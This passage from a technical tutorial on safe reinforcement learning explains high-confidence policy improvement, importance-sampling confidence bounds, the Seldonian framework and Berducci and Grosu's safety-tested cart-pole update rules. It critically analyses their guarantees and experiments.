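A strict ranking keeps only the policies that meet the safety budget, then only those with the highest reward, and uses comfort only to break ties. Here it selects the 20% mixture, however uncomfortable. Comfort would matter if another fast action had the same reward and safety cost but a discomfort of 0.5. The ranking would then choose that action, lowering total discomfort to 0.26. A designer can soften the ranking by accepting any policy within, say, 5% of the best reward. The fast share can then fall to about 16%, which also lowers discomfort to about 0.26,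 without the extra action.

HPRS is meant to produce a strict ranking, but when the conditions of the invariance theorem hold, it gives comfort less influence than a strict ranking would. The two fast actions would then have equal shaped returns, so the agent could learn either one. An engineer who needs a particular level of comfort is probably better off with a budget, or with a ranking that allows a small loss of reward.

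## Testing a policy before using it: high-confidence policy improvement

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the next policy will be better than the current one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that returns a new policy only if recorded data support it. The user chooses a failure probability δ and a performance level ρ₋, usually an estimate of the baseline policy's expected return. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "no solution found", and the probability that it returns a policy with an expected return below ρ₋ is at most δ.

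Here, "safe" refers to reward, and there is no separate cost. In the two-action example, suppose the baseline plays fast 20% of the time. Always playing fast would raise the expected reward from 5.2 to 10, so that policy should pass the test with enough data, even though its cost is three times the budget. A CMDP therefore needs tests on its costs as well, but the statistics are easier to follow with reward alone.

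### Searching and testing on separate data

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return, meaning a number that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "no solution found".

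With 900 episodes, the search uses 180 and the safety test uses 720.

Using separate data to choose a policy and to test it avoids the multiple-comparisons problem. If δ is 0.05, the test passes any given bad policy with probability at most 5%. If the algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, the probability of a mistake can reach 10%. With 100 bad policies and independent errors of 5% each, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's 2015 dissertation, reports that choosing and testing a policy on the same data produced far too many errors in preliminary experiments. When the data are split, the algorithm can compare any number of policies during the search without weakening the guarantee, because it runs only one of them on the test set.

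The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, not the fraction of returned policies that are bad, so a user can't conclude that a policy that passes at δ = 0.05 is good with 95% probability. Suppose only 10% of candidates are good, and a good one passes half the time, while a bad one passes 5% of the time. Then 5% of all runs return a good policy and 4.5% return a bad one, so 47% of the returned policies are bad. This is a pessimistic case, since most bad policies fall well short of ρ₋ and pass less often than δ allows.

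The method also does not guarantee that the policy will ever change. Thomas renamed it "safe policy improvement" in his dissertation because the original name wrongly implied that improvement was highly probable. An older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, does guarantee a change if the current policy is far enough from optimal. In Thomas's small test problem, however, it needed more episodes to make its first change than his methods needed to get close to the optimum.

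### Estimating the return of a policy that has never run

The test set contains episodes from older policies, so the algorithm needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's performance from another's data. It uses importance sampling. For an episode τ collected by policy π_b, the estimate of the candidate's return is

$$\hat\rho(\pi_c\mid\tau,\pi_b)=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

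where R(τ) is the episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product is the importance weight. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets out, it equals the probability of the whole episode under the candidate divided by its probability under π_b. The environment's transition probabilities are the same in both and cancel, so the method needs no dynamics model.

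In the two-action example, suppose the data come from a policy that plays fast 20% of the time, and the candidate plays fast 40% of the time. Fast episodes get a weight of 2 and slow ones a weight of 0.75. Without rescaling the rewards, the average weighted reward is 0.2 × 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 4 = 6.4, which is the candidate's expected reward.

The method can't evaluate actions that never occur in the data. If the data come from "always slow" and the candidate plays fast 20% of the time, every recorded episode has a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is 3.2 instead of 5.2. This error is conservative because returns are never negative, so leaving some out can only lower the estimate. But the low estimates also mean that a company whose policy never varies will struggle to get any alternative approved.

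Long episodes are a more serious problem, because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%, each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9. Over 100 steps, an episode with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of 0.6, and the variance of the weights is a manageable 1.7. If the candidate's probabilities are 80% and 20%, the variance is about 23 trillion.

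With continuous actions, the variance of the weights can even be infinite. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) states that this happens for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution if the candidate's action variance is at least twice that of the policy that collected the data.

### Three lower bounds

In a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), the same three researchers measured how such weights affect standard confidence bounds. They used a simplified version of Mountain Car, a test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. In 100,000 episodes, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, subtracts a margin proportional to the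 largest possible value, so it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 even though the quantity being estimated can't be negative.

Their solution replaces every weighted return X above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y = min(X, c), n test episodes and sample variance s² of Y, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

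$$\rho(\pi_c)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A high threshold makes the second term large, while a low one reduces the average too much. In the Mountain Car data, the best threshold was around 100 and gave a bound of 0.154, quite close to the sample average. The proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the method sets aside one twentieth of the episodes to choose it.

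The formula also shows why this bound fails with few episodes. For δ = 0.05 and 40 test episodes, the second term is 0.22c. Thomas and colleagues require c to be at least 1, so this term lowers the bound by at least 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the returns don't vary. With 720 test episodes, the term is only 0.012c.

The other two methods give tighter bounds by assuming more. Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of s/√n from the sample average of the untruncated returns and assumes that this average is normally distributed. The assumption is reasonable with many episodes, but a few huge weights can make it inaccurate. The t-test is then usually too conservative, because a sample with an unusually high average also tends to have an unusually high variance, which lowers the bound.

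The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by drawing 2,000 new samples from the recorded returns, with replacement, and averaging each one. The lower bound is a low percentile of these averages, after a correction for bias and skewness known as BCa. If one of 40 episodes has an enormous weight, about 36% of the resamples will leave it out, so it has little effect on a low percentile. However, the bootstrap assumes that the recorded returns represent the true distribution well, which is doubtful with so few episodes.

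Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on a gamma distribution, whose long upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns. They computed 95% lower bounds 100,000 times for samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean.

| Bound | Extra assumption | How often the bound was too high (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated concentration inequality | None | Never |
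| Student's t | The sample average is normally distributed | Under 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| BCa bootstrap | The sample represents the true distribution | About 5% at every sample size |

They call the algorithm "safe" with the first bound and "semi-safe" with the other two, because those rely on a false but reasonable assumption. They defend the bootstrap by pointing out that medical researchers routinely use it in high-risk work. This shows that experts accept the approximation, but perhaps not for weights this extreme.

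### Choosing a candidate that can pass

The search has to find a policy that performs well and can pass the test. For each policy it considers, it uses the training set to predict what the lower bound would be with as many episodes as the test set contains. If the predicted bound reaches ρ₋, the policy's score is its estimated return. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The search therefore favors policies that are predicted to pass and, among these, the ones with the highest estimated return.

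Thomas and colleagues estimate the return with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance. The bias can lead to a poor candidate, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

With few training episodes, the search may choose a policy that looks excellent only because it gives large weights to a handful of lucky episodes. To prevent this, a second version of the algorithm considers only mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and some other policy π:

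$$\mu(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s).$$

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy chooses an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must choose it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation sets α by repeatedly choosing a policy on part of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

Mixing also limits the importance weights. The largest possible ratio for that action falls from 2.5 to 1.75, so the largest weight over ten steps falls from about 9,500 to 270. A cautious candidate is therefore easier to evaluate and less likely to be a product of chance.

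### Repeated updates: Daedalus and Daedalus2

Daedalus repeats the procedure. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with only the initial policy. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated return for a fixed number of episodes, adding one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set. It then proposes and tests a candidate. If the candidate passes and also looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

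The guarantee holds separately for each test, so the union bound applies again: the probability of at least one mistake over k tests is at most min(1, kδ). For 20 tests at δ = 0.05, this bound is 1. The published paper incorrectly gives the bound as min(1, 2δ), which would be 0.1 for the same tests. Thomas (2017) corrects the error in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*; his dissertation already had the correct formula.

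If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one mistake would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Thomas notes that nobody has shown this for Daedalus, because its tests share training data. Lowering δ to 0.0025 per test keeps the total at 0.05 but raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.7. The strict bound then needs about 1.8 times as many test episodes for the same margin, which is a fairly modest increase.

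A user who doesn't know the number of tests in advance can give test number k a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never total more than 0.05, however many tests are run. The 20th test then has a failure probability of 0.00012 and needs about 2.6 times as many episodes as a single test at 0.05. In either scheme, failed tests count too, because an operator who tests a candidate every week and adopts one in week 20 has had 20 chances to make a mistake.

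Emptying the test set wastes data, and Daedalus2 omits this step. Its test set keeps growing, which allows tighter bounds, but the old test data can now influence the candidates later tested on them. Suppose Daedalus2 wrongly approves policy 1 based on the first batch of test data. Running policy 1 then produces the next training data, which shape candidate 2, and candidate 2 is tested partly on that first batch. The weighted returns in that test may no longer be unbiased, so the proof doesn't apply. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to choose which approved policy to run, which adds another dependence.

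Thomas and colleagues argue that the effect is small because it occurs mainly through a yes-or-no result, and they expect the strict bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh it. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. With the strict bound, Daedalus2's guarantee is exact only until the first policy change, because the test results don't influence data collection before then.

### What the experiments found

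Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on three problems, with δ = 0.05 and ρ₋ set to the estimated performance of the initial policy. The simplest was a 4 × 4 grid, in which the agent loses 1 point per step as it crosses from one corner to the opposite corner. The others were Mountain Car and an advertising problem based on data from a Fortune 20 company.

Thomas and colleagues applied the one-off algorithm to Mountain Car. The strict bound allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 episodes and no cross-validation, it never allowed a change, as the arithmetic above would suggest. All three bounds led to an optimal policy with 5,000 episodes. The bootstrap produced improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Thomas and colleagues call these "high-confidence guarantees", which is too strong for an approximate method with about 40 test episodes.

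Repeating the procedure made better use of the data. With 200 Mountain Car episodes and either of the approximate bounds, the one-off algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached 0.7 to 0.86. Each improved policy visits more useful parts of the problem, so its episodes provide more information about even better policies.

Mistaken approvals were rare. The grid and advertising problems had none, and in Mountain Car the error rate was below 0.6% for every combination of methods, compared with the 5% allowed. All the repeated experiments used Daedalus2, which reuses test data, so these results support the claim that reuse does little harm. The error rate was also far below the formal bound. Daedalus2 ran a test every 50 episodes in Mountain Car, or 18 tests in 900 episodes, so even if each test keeps its 5% guarantee, the union bound on the chance of at least one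 mistaken approval is 90%.

The advertising result is weaker evidence. It comes from only ten independent trials, and seeing no mistakes in ten trials is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. The visitors were also simulated. According to the companion paper, Adobe, where the researchers worked, built a simulator from website data. The later experiment differs only in the company that supplied the data.

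Thomas and colleagues also show in the companion paper that confirming a small gain can require a lot of data. Their simulated visitors saw up to 20 advertisements each and clicked on about 0.38% of them under the old policy and 0.43% under the new one. The strict bound required 2 million episodes to establish the improvement with 95% confidence. If clicks are roughly independent, about 2,600 episodes collected with the new policy itself would give a t-test an even chance of detecting the difference. Most of the 2 million episodes are therefore needed because the test uses another policy's data and a bound without approximations. The company could collect that many episodes because its website received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a hospital couldn't collect nearly as many.

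### The assumptions and newer bounds

Even the strict bound assumes a stationary environment, in which the rules for starting states, transitions and rewards stay the same. This assumption is doubtful in advertising, where tastes and campaigns change. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason, and that the guarantees are only approximate if the assumption fails. Their experiments can't show how much this matters because they use a fixed simulator, which is stationary by construction. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) estimates performance at a future date by reweighting past periods as well as past actions. The action ratios still have to be bounded for the variance of this estimate to stay finite.

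The method also needs the exact probability with which the old policy chose each action. A company can log these probabilities for its own software, but nobody has them for the decisions of doctors or drivers. If the recorded probabilities are 5% too low at every step, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is 2.8 times too large. The lower bound may then be too high, and a bad policy may pass the test. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) studies the use of estimated probabilities, which the 2015 proof doesn't cover.

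*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) improves the bounds by deriving them from betting strategies, for problems with one decision per episode. It also obtains an upper bound on a policy's value by applying the lower bound to 1 minus the reward, and the same method works equally well for costs. Truncating the weighted costs directly and then taking an upper bound would be a mistake, because truncation would hide rare disasters.

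*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents truncation as the standard way to certify a minimum return, again with a threshold chosen independently of the evaluation data. The survey also describes a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds valid for both selecting and evaluating a policy, which could reduce the need for a separate test set. *GIPO* (2026) damps large weights smoothly so that Hoeffding's inequality applies, but its bound is on an adjusted measure of improvement, not the true return.

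Other methods add a learned model. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes "doubly robust" intervals, which combine importance sampling with a direct estimate of the policy's value. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build confidence intervals from combined real and synthetic data, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the bootstrap to a model with finitely many states.

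In Daedalus2, earlier results influence later data collection. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) handles this kind of data with a version of the central limit theorem that allows such dependence. Its intervals are valid only asymptotically and require a convergent variance estimate, which is difficult to construct. A similar approach might give Daedalus2 a firmer basis, but not the exact guarantee of the original Daedalus.

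### From reward to any measurable harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to harms other than low reward. They call it the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the designer has to build an algorithm a that satisfies

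$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the randomness comes from the data D. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own g and δ. The algorithm again splits the data, chooses a candidate and either approves it or returns "no solution found". Algorithms that depend on approximations such as the t-test are "quasi-Seldonian", the counterpart of semi-safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same pattern to language models.

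For reinforcement learning, g compares the expected harm of the new policy with that of the initial one. The user only needs to recognise harm in a recorded episode. If an episode scores 1 when something bad happens and 0 otherwise, a policy is acceptable if bad episodes are no more frequent than under the initial policy. The 2015 algorithm is the special case in which the only harm is a fall in reward.

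Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose the insulin dose before each meal, an episode was one day, and the harm was low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. They compared a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, whose guarantee is approximate, with an ordinary algorithm whose reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did, and it improved the treatment with one to five months of data.

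Thomas and colleagues also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the framework can only limit harms that the user has defined. In the diabetes task, a policy could pass the test on low blood sugar while making dangerously high blood sugar more common, unless the user also constrained that.

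## Letting a learned model propose and real data decide: the cart-pole update rule

The Seldonian framework can test a policy for any harm that shows up in recorded episodes. Berducci and Grosu build on it for CMDPs, where the harms are the safety costs, and they repeat the test throughout learning. They call an update routine "correct by construction" if it takes the current policy π, episodes collected with π and a failure probability δ, and returns a policy π′ such that

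$$\Pr\Big(V_{C_i}(\pi')\le V_{C_i}(\pi)\ \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,k\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here k is the number of safety costs, which is 3 in the cart-pole task with the hanging obstacle. The definition rules out an update that halves collisions but makes falls slightly more common. It doesn't require any progress, so a routine that always returns π satisfies it.

The costs in this definition are discounted, which can hide an increase in crashes. With γ = 0.99, a policy that crashes at step 20 in 10% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.082. A policy that crashes at step 150 in 30% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.066, so the definition allows a switch to the policy that crashes three times as often. Leaving the safety costs undiscounted avoids this.

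### Two routines with the same test

In each round, the agent runs its current policy and adds the new episodes to its data set, along with the probability of each action it took. It also estimates the current policy's safety costs, which normally serve as the thresholds for the next policy. It then calls one of two routines.

Safe model-free policy improvement (SMFPI) works as follows:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
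2. Make a copy of the current policy and update it several times on the training set.
3. Use the test set to compute an upper confidence bound on each safety cost of the updated copy, with a failure probability of δ/k per cost.
4. If every bound is at or below its threshold, return the copy. Otherwise, go back and update it further. After L failed attempts, return the current policy.

The updates use a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. The returns include the shaped rewards from HPRS. A basic policy gradient needs new data after every update, because old episodes come from an older policy. Berducci and Grosu warn that many updates on the same episodes can produce a catastrophically bad policy.

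Safe model-based policy improvement (SMBPI) changes only how the candidate policy is trained. It fits a dynamics model to the training set, simulates rollouts of the current candidate in that model, and updates the candidate on those rollouts. The model-free learner therefore gets new data after each update without acting in the real environment.

The dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the change in the state as a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for each state variable. A rollout starts from a real recorded state and runs for a fixed number of steps, with a randomly chosen network making the prediction at each step. The networks should largely agree where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are scarce. When they disagree, repeated rollouts from the same state diverge, which makes it harder for the learner to exploit an error in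 any single network. A small ensemble can leave a large bias, while a large one takes more computation and memory.

Berducci and Grosu assume that the reward and cost functions are known, so the networks only have to predict states, though they could also learn to predict rewards and costs. They suggest two ways to discourage violations during the rollouts. The routine can send the agent to an absorbing state with a large repeated penalty, or it can subtract the costs from the reward with multipliers that it adjusts during training. Neither method guarantees that the candidate is safe, which is why the test is needed.

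### How model errors affect the update

For each recorded episode, the test multiplies the real cost by the importance weight:

$$X=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The states, actions and costs come from the real environment, so the dynamics model doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the model predicts that a tilted pole falls more slowly than it really does. The learner may then find a policy that tilts the pole too far but clears the obstacle in nearly every rollout. If the current policy sometimes tilted the pole that far, the test set contains episodes in which the pole fell. The candidate is more likely to take the actions in those episodes, so the episodes get large weights and raise its estimated cost.

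When the test rejects this candidate, the agent has wasted some computation but keeps its current policy. A very inaccurate model can stop all progress by repeatedly proposing bad candidates. It can also increase the share of approved policies that are bad, even though the bound on the probability of wrongly approving any one candidate stays the same.

The model also can't replace the real episodes needed for testing. If an update requires 500 training episodes and 2,000 test episodes, even a perfect model that needs no training data saves only 20% of the episodes. It could save more if its better candidates passed the test after fewer attempts.

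### One test in numbers

Suppose a test set gives n cost estimates with an average of X̄ and a standard deviation of s. The upper bound from Student's t-test is

$$U=\bar X+t_{1-\delta/k,\;n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where t is a percentile of Student's distribution. With one safety cost and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.65 for 200 estimates. If the average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.30, the bound is 0.08 + 1.65 × 0.30/√200 = 0.115. A threshold of 0.10 therefore rejects the candidate, although its estimated cost is lower than the threshold.

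| Cost estimates | Safety costs tested | Upper bound | Decision at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.115 | Reject |
| 200 | 2 | 0.122 | Reject |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.091 | Accept |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.093 | Accept |

Adding a second cost makes little difference, because halving the failure probability raises the multiplier only from 1.65 to 1.97. The number of episodes matters much more. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, about 610 estimates would be enough to accept the candidate on one cost.

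A standard deviation of 0.30 is also optimistic. If every episode had a weight of 1 and a cost of either 0 or 1, an average of 0.08 would already give a standard deviation of 0.27. The example therefore describes a candidate very close to the current policy, at least in episodes that end in a violation.

### What the proof leaves out

Berducci and Grosu prove that both routines are correct by construction. If a routine returns the old policy, no cost has increased. If it returns a new one, that policy has passed k tests, each with a failure probability of δ/k, so by the union bound the probability that any cost has increased is at most δ.

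The proof explicitly assumes that the average cost estimates are normally distributed. This makes the routines semi-safe in the terminology of Thomas and colleagues, which is a weaker guarantee than "correct by construction" suggests. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses the same term for policies that pass a t-test.

There are further gaps between the proof and the pseudocode that Berducci and Grosu don't discuss. The numerical examples below are illustrations, not measurements of their algorithm.

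The proof covers one test of one candidate, but a routine may test up to L versions of the candidate on the same test set and return the first that passes. Berducci and Grosu divide δ by the number of costs, k, but not by the number of attempts. With ten attempts at δ = 0.05, the union bound only limits the probability of a mistake to 50%. The actual probability is probably much lower, because successive versions are similar and their tests will often give the same result. Using δ/(kL) for each test brings the bound back to δ within one call of the routine, since the training doesn't use the test set.

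Each call splits the whole data set again, so an episode used to train the current policy may later be in the test set. Because the new candidate starts as a copy of the current policy, it may be tested on data that shaped it. In SMBPI, the dynamics model may also carry over from earlier rounds, along with information from those episodes. Assigning each episode permanently to training or testing would remove this direct overlap, but earlier test results would still influence later candidates, as in Daedalus2. An exact guarantee therefore needs new test data after each accepted update.

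The proof assumes the threshold is the old policy's true cost, but the algorithm only has an estimate of it. Suppose the old and new policies are equally safe, and the algorithm estimates both costs with the same precision from separate data. The new policy should pass at most 5% of the time, but it passes about 12% of the time because the algorithm may overestimate the old policy's cost. Using the same episodes for both estimates usually reduces this error because the estimates tend to rise and fall together.

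Berducci and Grosu also let the user set the threshold to a fixed acceptable cost. This avoids estimating the old policy's cost, but the theorem no longer follows, because a new policy can stay within the threshold and still be less safe than the old one.

### Why costs are harder to test than rewards

Heavy upper tails tend to make the t-test's lower bound on returns cautious, but they have the opposite effect on its upper bound on costs. When a sample of costs happens to contain none of the huge values, its average and standard deviation are both too low, so the bound is too low as well.

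For example, suppose a candidate's cost estimate is 0 in 99% of episodes and 10 in the other 1%, so its expected cost is 0.1. A sample of 200 episodes has a 13% chance of containing only zeros, in which case the upper bound is also zero. The "95%" upper bound is therefore wrong at least 13% of the time. If the same numbers were returns, the lower bound would be wrong in under 2% of samples.

Statisticians in other fields also adjust for skewed data. *ProUCL Version 3.0* (2015), a US Environmental Protection Agency document about the agency's statistical software, lists several upper limits for an unknown average. Two of them adjust for skewness, and the document recommends one for large skewed data sets and the other for mildly skewed data.

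*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses a bootstrap instead of the standard t-test because importance sampling produces heavy tails and data from several policies have unequal variances. The second problem also applies to Berducci and Grosu's growing data set. The bootstrap's coverage error can shrink faster as the sample grows, but resampling can't recover a rare disaster that the sample doesn't contain. In the example, if all 200 estimates are zero, every bootstrap average is zero too.

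The normal approximation may fail even with a very large sample, because the central limit theorem usually requires finite variance. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this problem for single-step action ratios, using a tail index that is higher when extreme ratios are more common. An index below one half ensures finite variance, and an index below one third gives tighter control of the error in finite samples.

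Actions missing from the data are an even bigger problem, because leaving them out makes estimates of a policy's returns cautious but underestimates its costs. If the current policy never tilts the pole far enough to make it fall, the data contain no falls from large tilts, and a candidate policy that tilts it further may have an estimated cost of zero. A dynamics model worsens this problem because the learner can discover such actions in the model's rollouts without trying them in the real environment.

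A candidate can pass for this reason even when the old policy has some chance of taking every action. Suppose the old policy draws the force on the cart from a normal distribution, and the candidate shifts the average force by half a standard deviation at every step. Over 200 steps, the median importance weight under the old policy is about one in 70 billion, and only about one episode in 5,000 has a weight of 1 or more. The estimate is correct on average only because of extremely rare episodes with enormous weights, and a sample of 200 episodes is unlikely to contain any of them. If the recorded violations happened late in their episodes, the candidate's estimated cost will usually be close to zero, whatever its real cost is. A large, unsafe change may therefore pass more easily than a small one.

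The test can also stop working once the current policy is safe. If none of the recorded episodes contains a violation, the estimated cost of every possible candidate is zero. The estimated cost of the current policy is also zero, so the upper bound equals the threshold and the candidate passes. Keeping episodes from earlier, less safe policies makes this less likely, but using only new test data, which is the repair for mixed training and test data, makes it more likely.

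### Repairing the test

The most useful repair is to estimate how often the candidate is safe, a reversal taken from *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*. If each episode costs at most 1, the test can compute a lower bound on the expected value of 1 minus the cost, then subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the expected cost. Missing actions lower the estimate of safety and so raise the bound on cost. If nearly all the weights are close to zero, the estimated safety is also close to zero, and the candidate fails the test.

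This repair can require far more data, because the calculation now includes the weight of every safe episode. Suppose the candidate shifts the average force by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 200 steps. The weights then have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If almost every episode is safe, the t-test needs about 43,000 episodes for a margin of 0.02, compared with 610 in the worked example. The truncated bound from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* would remove the normality assumption but need even more data.

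Hoeffding's inequality also avoids assuming normality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses a t-test for its upper bound and shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead. However, when episodes are long and importance-weighted, Hoeffding's inequality is usually as uninformative as it was in Mountain Car.

*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) accounts for uncertainty in the old policy's cost by comparing the new and old policies with Welch's t-test, which includes the variance of both. A more cautious method computes a lower bound on the old policy's cost and an upper bound on the new policy's cost, each with failure probability δ/2, and accepts the new policy only if the upper bound is no higher than the lower bound.

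The table shows what these changes would require if the estimated costs stayed at 0.10 for the old policy and 0.08 for the new one. It assumes one safety cost, standard deviations of 0.30 and δ = 0.05, and it leaves out the problems with skewed costs and missing actions.

| Version of the test | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Published test, with the old cost treated as exact | 610 |
| Same test, with δ divided among ten attempts | 1,500 |
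| Welch's test on separate samples | 1,200 per policy |
| Separate bounds on the old and new costs | 3,500, which both bounds can share |

When the current policy has collected all the test episodes, a paired test can do better than the published one. For each episode, it subtracts the recorded cost from the importance-weighted cost, then checks whether the average difference is below zero. Suppose 20 of 200 episodes end in a violation, and each of those has a weight of 0.8. The published test gives an upper bound of 0.108 and rejects the candidate at a threshold of 0.10. The paired test gives an upper bound of −0.013 on the change in cost and accepts the candidate. It accounts for the uncertainty in both costs, though equal weights are an unusually favourable case. The paired test is still vulnerable to rare disasters and missing actions, so it is best suited to small updates with many recorded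 violations.

### The cart-pole experiment

Berducci and Grosu tested SMFPI on a simpler cart-pole task without the hanging obstacle. The agent started from a random policy and had to stay close to a goal and keep the pole balanced for 200 steps. They compared SMFPI with a plain policy gradient, which applies every proposed update without a safety test. They used δ = 0.05, two learning rates (which set the size of each update) and five runs.

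At a learning rate of 0.025, both SMFPI and the plain policy gradient increased the expected return and reduced the expected cost, but the plain policy gradient learned faster. At 0.25, the plain policy gradient's updates were too large, and its costs swung dramatically during training. SMFPI still improved, with much less variation between runs, and its average cost fell steadily. Its estimated cost in individual runs fluctuated slightly, which Berducci and Grosu suggest may be due to small batches of data or to the 5% failure probability.

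These results support using the test in practice, since an engineer may not know the right learning rate in advance and trying several can be dangerous. However, this protection delays learning, because SMFPI doesn't update its policy until it has enough data to pass the test. With a well-chosen learning rate, the simpler method was faster and also reduced the cost.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence for the 95% guarantee. Berducci and Grosu report learning curves but don't count how many accepted updates made the policy less safe. Average cost over five runs can fall steadily even if some updates in individual runs are harmful. In a simulator, they could run each accepted policy thousands of times to measure its cost almost exactly. If the updates were independent, 59 accepted updates with no increase in cost would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

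Starting from a random policy also makes the task easier for the safety test. A random policy drops the pole often, so the data contain many violations. If a fall ends the episode, the episodes are also short, which keeps the importance weights moderate. The test is more likely to fail later, when violations are rare and episodes last all 200 steps. The five runs showed no obvious collapse at that stage, but one is still possible on harder tasks.

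The experiment didn't include SMBPI. Berducci and Grosu call it data-efficient because model-based methods generally need fewer real interactions, but they leave both its data efficiency and the scalability of off-policy evaluation during online learning to future work. The news list on Berducci's website, which runs to April 2024, doesn't mention a later test. The combination of an ensemble, a model-free learner and a test on real data therefore remains a plausible design without published results of its own.

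### A similar rule on simulated roads

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, tested a related model-free rule for self-driving cars. Their algorithm collects 39 episodes per round, 13 for training and 26 for testing. It produces a candidate policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in action probabilities. It uses a bootstrap to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return, and accepts the candidate only if the bound exceeds the estimated return of the current policy. It discards all the data after each accepted update, which keeps old episodes out of later tests, but it still reuses test data after a rejection. It also treats the current policy's estimated return as exact.

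They compared it with ordinary PPO and a rule-based driver in a traffic simulator. In one emergency, a truck 15 metres ahead suddenly cut in from the next lane. In another, a vehicle 10 metres ahead braked hard. They also tested ordinary driving on a congested three-lane motorway, with the rule-based driver as a fallback for both learned policies. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rates were with the new method, based on 100 test episodes.

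| Situation | Compared with PPO | Compared with the rule-based driver |
|---|---|---|
| Truck cutting in | 20 | 73 |
| Vehicle braking | 0 | 100 |
| Motorway driving | 21 | 10 |

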